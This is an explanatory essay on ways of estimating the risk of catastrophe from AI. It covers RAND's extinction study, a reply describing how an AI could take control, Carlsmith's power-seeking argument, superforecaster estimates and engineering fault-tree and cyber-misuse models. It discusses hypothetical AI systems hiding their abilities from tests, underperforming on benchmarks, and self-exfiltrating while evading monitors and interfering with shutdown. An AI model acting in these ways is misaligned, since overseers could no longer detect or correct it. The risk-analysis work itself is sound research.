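These signs are hard to monitor. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. It also notes that AI models may behave differently when developers test them. Concealment is one of the four capabilities on the list, and if a system can hide its abilities, a test that doesn't find them is weak evidence that it lacks them.

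### An AI that is already in control

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects that the RAND team tested the wrong sequence of events. The Observatory, which works to draw attention to existential risks, argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make people give up. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands. The country had about nine million inhabitants, so by the Observatory's reckoning about 0.01% of the population died before it lost control of its future.

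The Observatory argues that an AI could do the same, perhaps helped by propaganda that made people unwilling to resist, or by stolen money to hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so it would not need one overwhelming attack.

If its premise is right, this argument seriously weakens RAND's list of requirements. An AI that already ruled would not have to hide, would control physical systems, and could order people to build the robots that would later replace them. Only the objective of causing extinction would still be a separate requirement. Many of the obstacles in the three cases also depend on free people noticing the danger, isolating themselves or fighting back.

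The argument's weakest part is its premise. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could carry out further threats. A hostile AI would first need comparable power over the whole world, and the Observatory describes how it might get that power but doesn't show that it could. The Observatory calls such scenarios speculative and says that calculation would do little to prove or disprove them. Its reply therefore shifts the question from whether AI could kill everyone to whether AI could take lasting control, which the RAND team did not set out to answer.

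Vermeer has since examined an earlier stage of the same problem in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which considers what a government could do about a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. The options are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI. All three depend on someone outside the AI's control still being able to act, which the officials in RAND's crisis exercises also assume.

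### Methods nobody has thought of

The Observatory also objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. A system much more intelligent than its opponents might invent another method, and the Observatory doubts that anyone can predict what it would choose.

This is logically correct. Three cases cannot show that extinction is impossible, and Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon do not claim that they do. They also accept that an attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. They add that even a surviving population large enough to recover might die out, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points make the figure of 800,000 survivors less reassuring.

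Vermeer argues that predictions about entirely new technologies are of little use to policymakers, such as the claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly use something like nanotechnology to wipe people out. The Los Angeles Times column quotes him as saying that forecasts of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly told Scripps News that it must be possible to disprove scientific claims.

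A weapon that nobody can specify may still be possible, but that possibility doesn't make extinction likely. Part of RAND's reasoning would apply to any new weapon. It would still have to reach people on every continent, including those who had gone into hiding, and something would have to keep it working for as long as that took.

The RAND team's finding about intent is harder to extend to other scenarios. The team writes that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", but it did not examine slow, unintended routes such as the mass starvation in one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories. To show that all routes to extinction require intent, an analyst would need to explain why such a process would stop before it killed everyone.

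### The probability of an attempt, and outcomes short of extinction

Estimating the risk of deliberate extinction by AI requires the probability that an attempt occurs and the probability that it succeeds. The RAND team estimated neither. Their work is relevant to the second because it shows that an attacker would face severe constraints, but an attempt that is very hard for the systems of 2025 could be easier for later ones. Vermeer mentions that forecasters often put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0 and 10%, but we can't determine from his study which end of that range is more accurate.

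Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened extinction. The Observatory calls this an irresponsible "wait and see" approach. The physical analysis cannot settle their dispute, which depends on how large the risk is and how much of it people should accept for AI's benefits.

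The study also doesn't cover disempowerment without extinction. A system seeking only power could keep people alive to maintain its power stations, so at least two of the four requirements would no longer apply. Some of Vermeer's colleagues worry more about outcomes of this general kind. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux fears a "slow-moving catastrophe" of accumulating harms, much like the one Kasirzadeh describes. Jonathan Welburn, on the same panel, fears a society in which the owners of capital hold all the new technology, wealth and power. He expects that state to be temporary, although it could do harm for generations.

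## Arguments that break the risk into steps and multiply the probabilities

RAND's study left open how likely an AI catastrophe is. Few people can judge that directly, so some philosophers divide the question into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a roughly 5% chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised the figure to more than 10%. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, went through the same steps and got a much lower figure.

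### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Suppose a traveller has an 80% chance of catching her first train and, if she catches it, a 50% chance of making her connection. In 100 such journeys she would catch the first train about 80 times and make the connection on about half of those, so her chance of completing the journey is 80% × 50%, or 40%. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

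*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B | A)

A longer chain works the same way, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were unrelated can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose a laboratory has two alarms and each fails on 10% of days. If the failures are unrelated, both alarms fail on 1% of days, but if the alarms share a power supply and always fail together, that rises to 10%. The steps towards an AI catastrophe may also be connected, since companies that ignore early accidents would probably handle later ones badly too.

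### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

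He worries, as in the paperclip story, about a system that seeks power as a means to a faulty objective. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, such a system would work against the people trying to contain it.

The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true.

1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
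2. **Incentives:** people have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
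5. **Disempowerment:** this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. **Catastrophe:** that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith thinks incentives could be weak if collections of specialised tools do most jobs well enough. He expects it to be very hard to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, but he is less sure about systems that only have to avoid doing so in the conditions they actually meet. Ordinary testing should expose many dangerous systems, and companies would fear liability and public anger. But a system might pretend to be safe, or a company in a race might deploy it despite doubts. He expects smaller accidents to give people some warning before any that cause a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six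 times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Even after such damage, governments could ban or recall the systems, so he doesn't treat disempowerment as inevitable.

He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Using low and high values for all the premises, he gets results from 1% or less to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations seem important that day. He also notes that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI. In his May 2022 note, he gives the new total of more than 10% but doesn't say which premises had changed.

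Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070 covers only power-seeking by misaligned systems. It leaves out misuse, and it would also miss the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, which needs no power-seeking AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten, in *The Precipice* (2020), covers a longer period. Carlsmith cites it as 10% by 2100 in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Carlsmith's estimate is therefore not necessarily more optimistic than Ord's.

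The wording of a premise can matter as much as the evidence for it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses premises that are similar to Carlsmith's but simpler. It replaces his comparison between two difficulties with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. That claim is much easier to satisfy, so a reader could accept Carlsmith's 40% for his premise and still give this one a far higher probability.

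### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probability of each premise. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and could change their answers until a final round in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each running product below is the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

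| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises would all hold, meaning that people would have the means and the motive to build APS systems and would find safe ones much harder to build. Their overall estimate is lower than his entirely because of the last three premises. The biggest part of the gap comes from disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs because the superforecasters expected people to regain control.

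The forecasters also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, so he sees less reason to defer to them on it. Even without this premise, the estimates remain far apart, because Carlsmith puts the probability of disempowerment at 5.4% and the forecasters put it at 0.5%.

Asked directly for the chance that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1%, about five times the product of their medians. One possible reason is that the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises:

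- Ana gives 10% and 90%, which multiply to 9%.
- Ben gives 90% and 10%, which also multiply to 9%.
- Cara gives 10% and 10%, which multiply to 1%.

The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. The median of the three people's own totals is 9%, even though nobody has made a mistake. A gap can also arise when forecasters give an overall figure that doesn't match their own answers on the premises. The published medians do not show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

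In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of 2.4%, but over a much longer period. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would exist by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to explain such a large gap.

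He moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments had not changed his mind much and their record on very long-term questions is less well established. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. Even so, he says the result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

Carlsmith's revised total dates from May 2022 and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023, so neither reflects the AI agents companies have built since. Faster progress should raise the probabilities of the first two premises, but even certainty about both would do little to settle the disagreement. If both were 100% and the rest were unchanged, Carlsmith's original product would rise to about 10% and the superforecasters' to about 0.3%.

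### Does the method favour low answers?

Some critics think that long chains produce low estimates whatever the facts are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith describes three ways a chain can mislead:

- People may fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.
- People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise pushes the total down.
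- The conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false.

Being slightly too cautious about each premise can make the overall probability much too low. If six premises should each get 98%, the correct overall probability is about 89%, but a forecaster who gives each of them 85% gets about 38%.

Nate Soares of MIRI (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure "much too low". He thinks it is more natural to start from the many ways things could go wrong. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen, and Soares's as disjunctive, because any one of several conditions could cause it.

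Multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for safety, rather than those needed for disaster, can make the danger look much larger. Suppose people stay safe only if researchers find a reliable way to control advanced AI, every leading developer uses it, and nobody else builds an uncontrolled system. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of staying safe is 51%, leaving a 49% chance of disaster. Someone with complete and consistent beliefs would get the same answer with either method, but real forecasters might not, because each framing makes different things easy to overlook.

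Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later joined the AI Futures Project, raised a similar objection when he reviewed the report. He compares the problem to a board game, in which good players look for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, that would have to be a position in which no developer anywhere releases a system that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to consider whether a particular system would disempower humanity, and to underestimate how much the number of developers matters.

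Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, including misuse of well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world can reach a state where nobody deploys such a system, and that the report could have made this clearer.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected to the conclusion itself in the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought the 5% estimate was far too confident, because it implies a 95% chance that the catastrophe won't happen by 2070. Carlsmith took the worry seriously but did not find it convincing by itself, because many possible disasters deserve a probability below 5%. He thought the evidence about AI had to settle the matter. Another participant, who had experience of political forecasting, defended the method. They said that people tend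 to overestimate the chance that a quarrel will lead to war, and that thinking through the steps in between usually corrects this.

Carlsmith's main reply to the charge of fallacy is that other methods can mislead too. Someone who uses very few premises, or who guesses the answer directly, may not notice how many separate things have to happen. A bias in one method does not show that another is better, and some events do require many conditions. He accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since somebody might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

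He also tried a shorter version with three premises. He assigned a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible, a 35% chance that, if so, safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20% chance that, if both hold, the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking with six.

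Lifland's own numbers are better evidence that a long chain need not produce a low answer. He gave Carlsmith's six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. His probabilities matched Carlsmith's on timelines and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but differed on the four premises in between, most of all on whether people would build safe systems and stop unsafe ones. The superforecasters' direct estimate is higher than the product of their probabilities for each step, as expected if the fallacy affected them, but it is only a fifth of Carlsmith's original estimate. The fallacy may therefore distort all of these numbers without explaining most of the difference between them.

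### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity could survive. They begin with a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either claim is false, and they find four main ways that could happen:

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
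|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI | Progress has been rapid, and developers are spending heavily |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such systems | Competitors have reasons to carry on, even if they all see the danger |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity | AI and people could compete for resources and control |
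| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Safeguards are fallible, and small risks build up over time |

Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough. To find the probability of doom, an analyst estimates the chance that each layer fails if the previous ones have failed, and multiplies the four estimates.

One of their examples is an "alignment fan", who gives technical plateau a 10% chance of success, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chances of failure are therefore 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%:

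0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.216, or 21.6%

Other inputs give very different results. Someone who gives every layer a 50% chance of success gets a 6.25% probability of destruction. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each one 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues write that this optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between the two estimates of destruction. The two estimates of survival, 99.99% and about 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

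The paper concludes that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of success, there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. The calculation shows how much confidence a low estimate requires, but it does not show that such confidence would be unreasonable. That depends on how convincing the difficulties in the table are.

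Cappelen and colleagues start from survival, but they still calculate the probability of doom as a chain in which every protection has to fail. Adding a protection therefore lowers the estimate. They leave open the possibility of "other survival stories", and a fifth story with a 50% chance of success when the first four had failed would halve the result. Forecasters may also still be too cautious with high probabilities, in this case the probability that each protection fails.

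Cappelen and colleagues' figures are also not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years. A constant annual risk of one in a thousand would add up to about 86% over 2,000 years. Improving safeguards could keep the total lower, as with Apollo Research's state of vulnerability, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new AI abilities to appear from time to time before anyone has learned to control them. They also define survival differently. It includes a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, which could count as disempowerment under Carlsmith's fifth premise.

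### Do theorems show that AI would seek power?

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rest partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that many different agents would seek it. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematical versions of this idea. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that their results fall well short of what the argument needs. He separates three claims:

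- **Goal Realization:** having power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many different intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

None of these claims follows automatically from the one before it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few of the many people who want some power try to rule the world.

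One of the theorems comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who also thought Carlsmith's estimate too low. Their 2015 model divides the universe into regions. A superintelligent agent moves resources between regions to try to maximize total value by its own standards. The agent is willing to drain a region it doesn't care about, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. Thorstad classes this as a result about how an agent trades one value against another, and says it adds little to familiar debates about such trade-offs.

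Alexander Turner and colleagues published another theorem in 2021, about agents that learn from rewards. It shows that anyone can turn a desirable reward function into many undesirable ones. Thorstad objects that this is little evidence of which reward functions designers would choose. The theorem also most directly supports the claim that agents will keep their options open and avoid being switched off, which is much weaker than the claim that they will seek control of the world.

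Thorstad raises further problems with theorems of this kind. Some of the dangers they describe may have simple technical fixes. The theorems often assume agents clever enough to defeat humanity, but use models of the agents' thinking that are too simple to capture even human thought. Many also assume agents with little moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements.

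Carlsmith anticipates some of these objections in his report, written three years before Thorstad's paper. He avoids relying on models in which an agent maximises a single measure of value, and defends his premises with informal arguments about how developers train and deploy AI. He also distinguishes understanding morality from caring about it. Learning what people mean by "good" would not make a chess program built to lose start trying to win. That answers the point about moral understanding, but Thorstad also asks for evidence that advanced systems would lack the motivation to act on it, and the chess analogy doesn't provide any.

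Carlsmith's argument may also work with a weaker assumption than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems. Each could seek a limited amount of money, computing power or influence, and together they could leave people with too little power to recover, even if none of them had tried to rule the world. Cappelen and colleagues offer further reasons that do not depend on the theorems. They expect competition over scarce resources and expect AI systems to resist human control, and they cite an experiment in which some AI systems sought power.

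If Thorstad persuaded a reader to lower the probability of alignment difficulty from 40% to 10%, Carlsmith's original total would fall from 5% to about 1.3%. But Thorstad's argument against the theorems gives a reason to lower that probability only to readers who had relied on them, because the failure of a proof that AI will seek power is not evidence that AI won't seek it.

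## Engineering risk models: fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Carlsmith's model multiplies six probabilities in a single chain. Engineers who study reactors and aircraft also face accidents too rare to estimate from past counts, but their machines can fail in many ways, so they use branching diagrams. Several researchers have now applied these diagrams to AI. Most of the numerical estimates so far concern AI-assisted crime, and the diagrams of existential catastrophe still mostly lack them.

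### How engineers model very rare accidents

US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this to about one catastrophe in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No manufacturer could fly an aircraft long enough to confirm that rate, so engineers estimate how often the parts fail and calculate how often the failures would combine.

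In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a similar analysis of power stations, the Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

An event tree works forwards from a first event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches as each safety system succeeds or fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses coolant once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. Radioactive material would escape once in a million years.

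Fault trees, which Critch and Russell borrowed for their taxonomy, work backwards from a failure that engineers call the top event. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Engineers often use fault trees and event trees together. For example, a fault tree for emergency cooling would supply the "one in 100" in the event tree.

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that together cause the top event but would not if any one of them were missing.

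### A worked example, and why dependence matters

A company might want to estimate the chance that one of its AI systems will copy itself to outside computers this year. For that to happen, the system has to try (A), and then either the monitoring software has to miss the attempt (B) or the emergency shutdown has to fail (C). The minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that would let the system succeed, are A with B, and A with C. A, B and C together would also be enough, but that set is not minimal because it would still be enough without B or without C.

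Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.05 for C, and that none affects the others:

*P*(B or C) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 0.145

*P*(top event) = 0.2 × 0.145 = 0.029, or 2.9%

The cut sets also show where to spend money. Perfect monitoring would reduce the risk to 1%, while a perfect shutdown procedure would reduce it only to 2%.

But a system that tries to escape might also hide from the monitoring software or interfere with the shutdown. If A raises the chance of "B or C" to 50%, the answer becomes 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, more than three times as high. The company could have measured the 14.5% correctly on systems that weren't trying to escape, but that figure would be wrong for a system that was. Two alarms can fail together because they share a power supply, but an AI system could also defeat its safeguards on purpose, so assuming that they fail independently is particularly risky.

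A Bayesian network can include this kind of dependence. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of the variables that influence it. Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If the company discovers that a safeguard has failed, the chance that its system tried to escape rises from 20% to 46%:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.8 × 0.145) ≈ 0.46

Had the failures been independent, the discovery would have told the company nothing about A.

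But the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard Bayesian network cannot represent feedback loops without extensions, which makes it awkward for processes like Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, where each harm worsens the others.

### The first diagrams of an AI catastrophe

In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence. They focused on a system that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, and took the tree's structure from existing writing on the subject. The tree combines features of the AI with failures by the people developing and managing it, and shows where someone could intervene. Barrett and Baum did not quantify the risk. They offered the tree as a foundation for later calculations, according to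 Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published its summary report in 2022, mapped disagreements as well as events. Its linked diagrams cover how people might build very capable AI, how quickly its abilities could grow, whether trained systems would develop goals of their own, whether safety research would help, and how people could lose control. The team drew on published arguments and discussions with experts. Their software can accept probabilities, but the report gives no overall probability of catastrophe.

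Both projects allow for several routes to disaster, while Carlsmith's model is a single chain. A reader can check the diagrams for missing routes, but neither diagram shows which routes contribute most of the risk.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a more recent example, also without probabilities. It is a "bow-tie" diagram, which joins a fault tree to an event tree at a central event, here the loss of effective control over a powerful AI agent. Rapid self-improvement or deception could lead to this loss unless testing or limits on computing power prevent it. Afterwards the agent could gain resources and cause worldwide harm unless people shut it down under an internationally coordinated plan.

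AI systems can't be divided into components with known failure rates. Engineers design a reactor's pumps and valves and can list most of the ways they fail, but developers train an AI model on data and have only a limited understanding of how it produces its answers. The model can also encounter situations that nobody anticipated. Some of the researchers whose work Jackson and colleagues review therefore prefer broad bands of likelihood and severity to exact figures.

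### SaferAI's method, from scenario to simulation

In December 2025 SaferAI published a method for turning tests of AI systems into estimates of yearly harm. For misuse, Murray and colleagues calculate the harm by multiplying four quantities:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The method has six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers sort attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and what kind of attack they use. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations. They kept a small number, favouring attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to change.
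2. Break each scenario into stages that an expert could reasonably judge. Smaller stages make easier questions, but experts may imagine different routes through them, and their combined answers may then describe no attack that could really happen.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents, and ask a specialist to check the result. To test this check, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer.
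4. Choose evidence of what AI can do. The researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and avoid any that the best systems already complete, because such tests no longer separate one system from another.
5. Ask experts how AI would change each number. An expert considers a particular benchmark task, supposes that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably complete, and estimates how likely an attacker with that system would be to succeed at a given stage. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, and each expert can revise them.
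6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value at random from each range, calculates the yearly harm and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible harms.

The fifth step can take an expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues also experiment with using language models to simulate experts.

They keep one kind of dependence by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that a pessimist's answers stay together. They leave out others, and for example don't increase the number of attackers when the chance of success rises, although easy profits would probably attract more criminals.

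The calculations also assume that benchmark scores reflect what AI systems can do. If testers fail to draw out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperforms, estimates that use those scores will be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other input if they added its probability to their models. It would matter at least as much in a model of loss of control, because a system hiding its abilities may be part of that scenario.

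### What the cyber-misuse models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They publish a full worked example for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Without AI, they estimate:

10 criminal groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

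This calculation multiplies best guesses that have wide ranges. The cost of recovering from an attack is most likely $650,000, with a 90% range from $300,000 to $1.5 million. With help from the best AI of October 2025, the most likely number of groups rises from 10 to about 12, but its 90% range is about 4 to 58, so that input alone could change the answer fifteenfold.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, who estimated the effect of AI for this scenario only. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the roles of five different security specialists. A human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

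On the scenario that both groups judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed much more and were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large. In the humans' results, a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected harm and pulled the average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

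One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently overlooking that estimate. The simulated experts sometimes judged that an AI system able to do a harder task would help attackers less, although they were told in the question that it could also do all the easier tasks.

At the October 2025 level of AI, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase. An AI able to complete all the benchmark tasks would raise the estimates further. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

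The estimate fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates had. Cutting off the high values lowers an average even if nothing else changes, so at least part of the fall may come from how the language model answers questions.

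Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions, and they leave out new defences that might use AI. Both choices could make the estimates too high, but the researchers think the method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses. The "current" systems in the models are now a year old. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the dollar figures, though both come almost entirely from simulated experts.

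The cyber models estimate a year's financial losses, not existential risk, and a $102 million loss differs from human extinction in kind, not just in size. They are relevant here because they test the method on a subject with far more data than there could be on an AI takeover. Even with that data, replacing one reasonable choice of experts with another changed some results by a factor of ten.

### What stands in the way, and whether loss of control can be modelled

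Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and published the resulting list of open problems in September 2026. Several of the problems had already appeared in SaferAI's work:

- Benchmarks are better at showing that an ability exists than at showing how often people would use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records seldom say what part AI played, and as attackers adopt AI it becomes harder to learn what they could do without it.
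- The number of possible dependencies grows faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs form ten pairs, and ten inputs form 45. Most existing models simply treat the inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others.
- Most models describe a single moment, while attackers, defenders and AI systems keep changing.
- Nobody can model every scenario, so a total for the chosen ones is likely to be a lower bound on the risk.
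- Analysts can check a flood model against records of floods, but they could check a model of AI catastrophe in that way only after the disaster it is meant to prevent.

The workshop participants favoured building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of a risk but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which would be useful to know. Researchers could also test individual stages, for example by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI system helps novices. Using language models as experts would save time, but it would be circular, because the systems estimating the danger would be of the same kind as those that may be dangerous.

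Loss of control cannot yet be modelled the way misuse can. Murray and colleagues believe their method should extend to it, because a loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. But they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that the third step works differently for loss of control, because without AI there is no risk of losing control of it. An analyst would have no past frequency to start from. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is also no agreed list of stages for loss of control, whereas cybersecurity specialists have long shared one for attacks.

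An analyst can still diagram how people might lose control of AI and ask experts for every number. Those numbers would be about as well supported as the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises. The diagram could include more routes and dependencies than his chain of premises, which is an advantage, but it would not add evidence. Slow disempowerment is even harder to model this way, since Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

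### Should regulators require such models?

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models are expected to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define those methods. California law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. A developer can publish a risk report without showing how likely such an outcome is.

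Touzet and colleagues compared five fields in which failures can do serious damage: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. In one arrangement they suggest, developers would have to build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a level of risk that society had decided to accept. They argue that numbers help regulators compare dangers and see where a safeguard would do most good. Numbers also make mistakes easier to detect. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in losses and losses stay flat, its builders have to explain why. A prediction of a "significant" increase is harder to refute, because the forecaster can say that the increase was small but significant.

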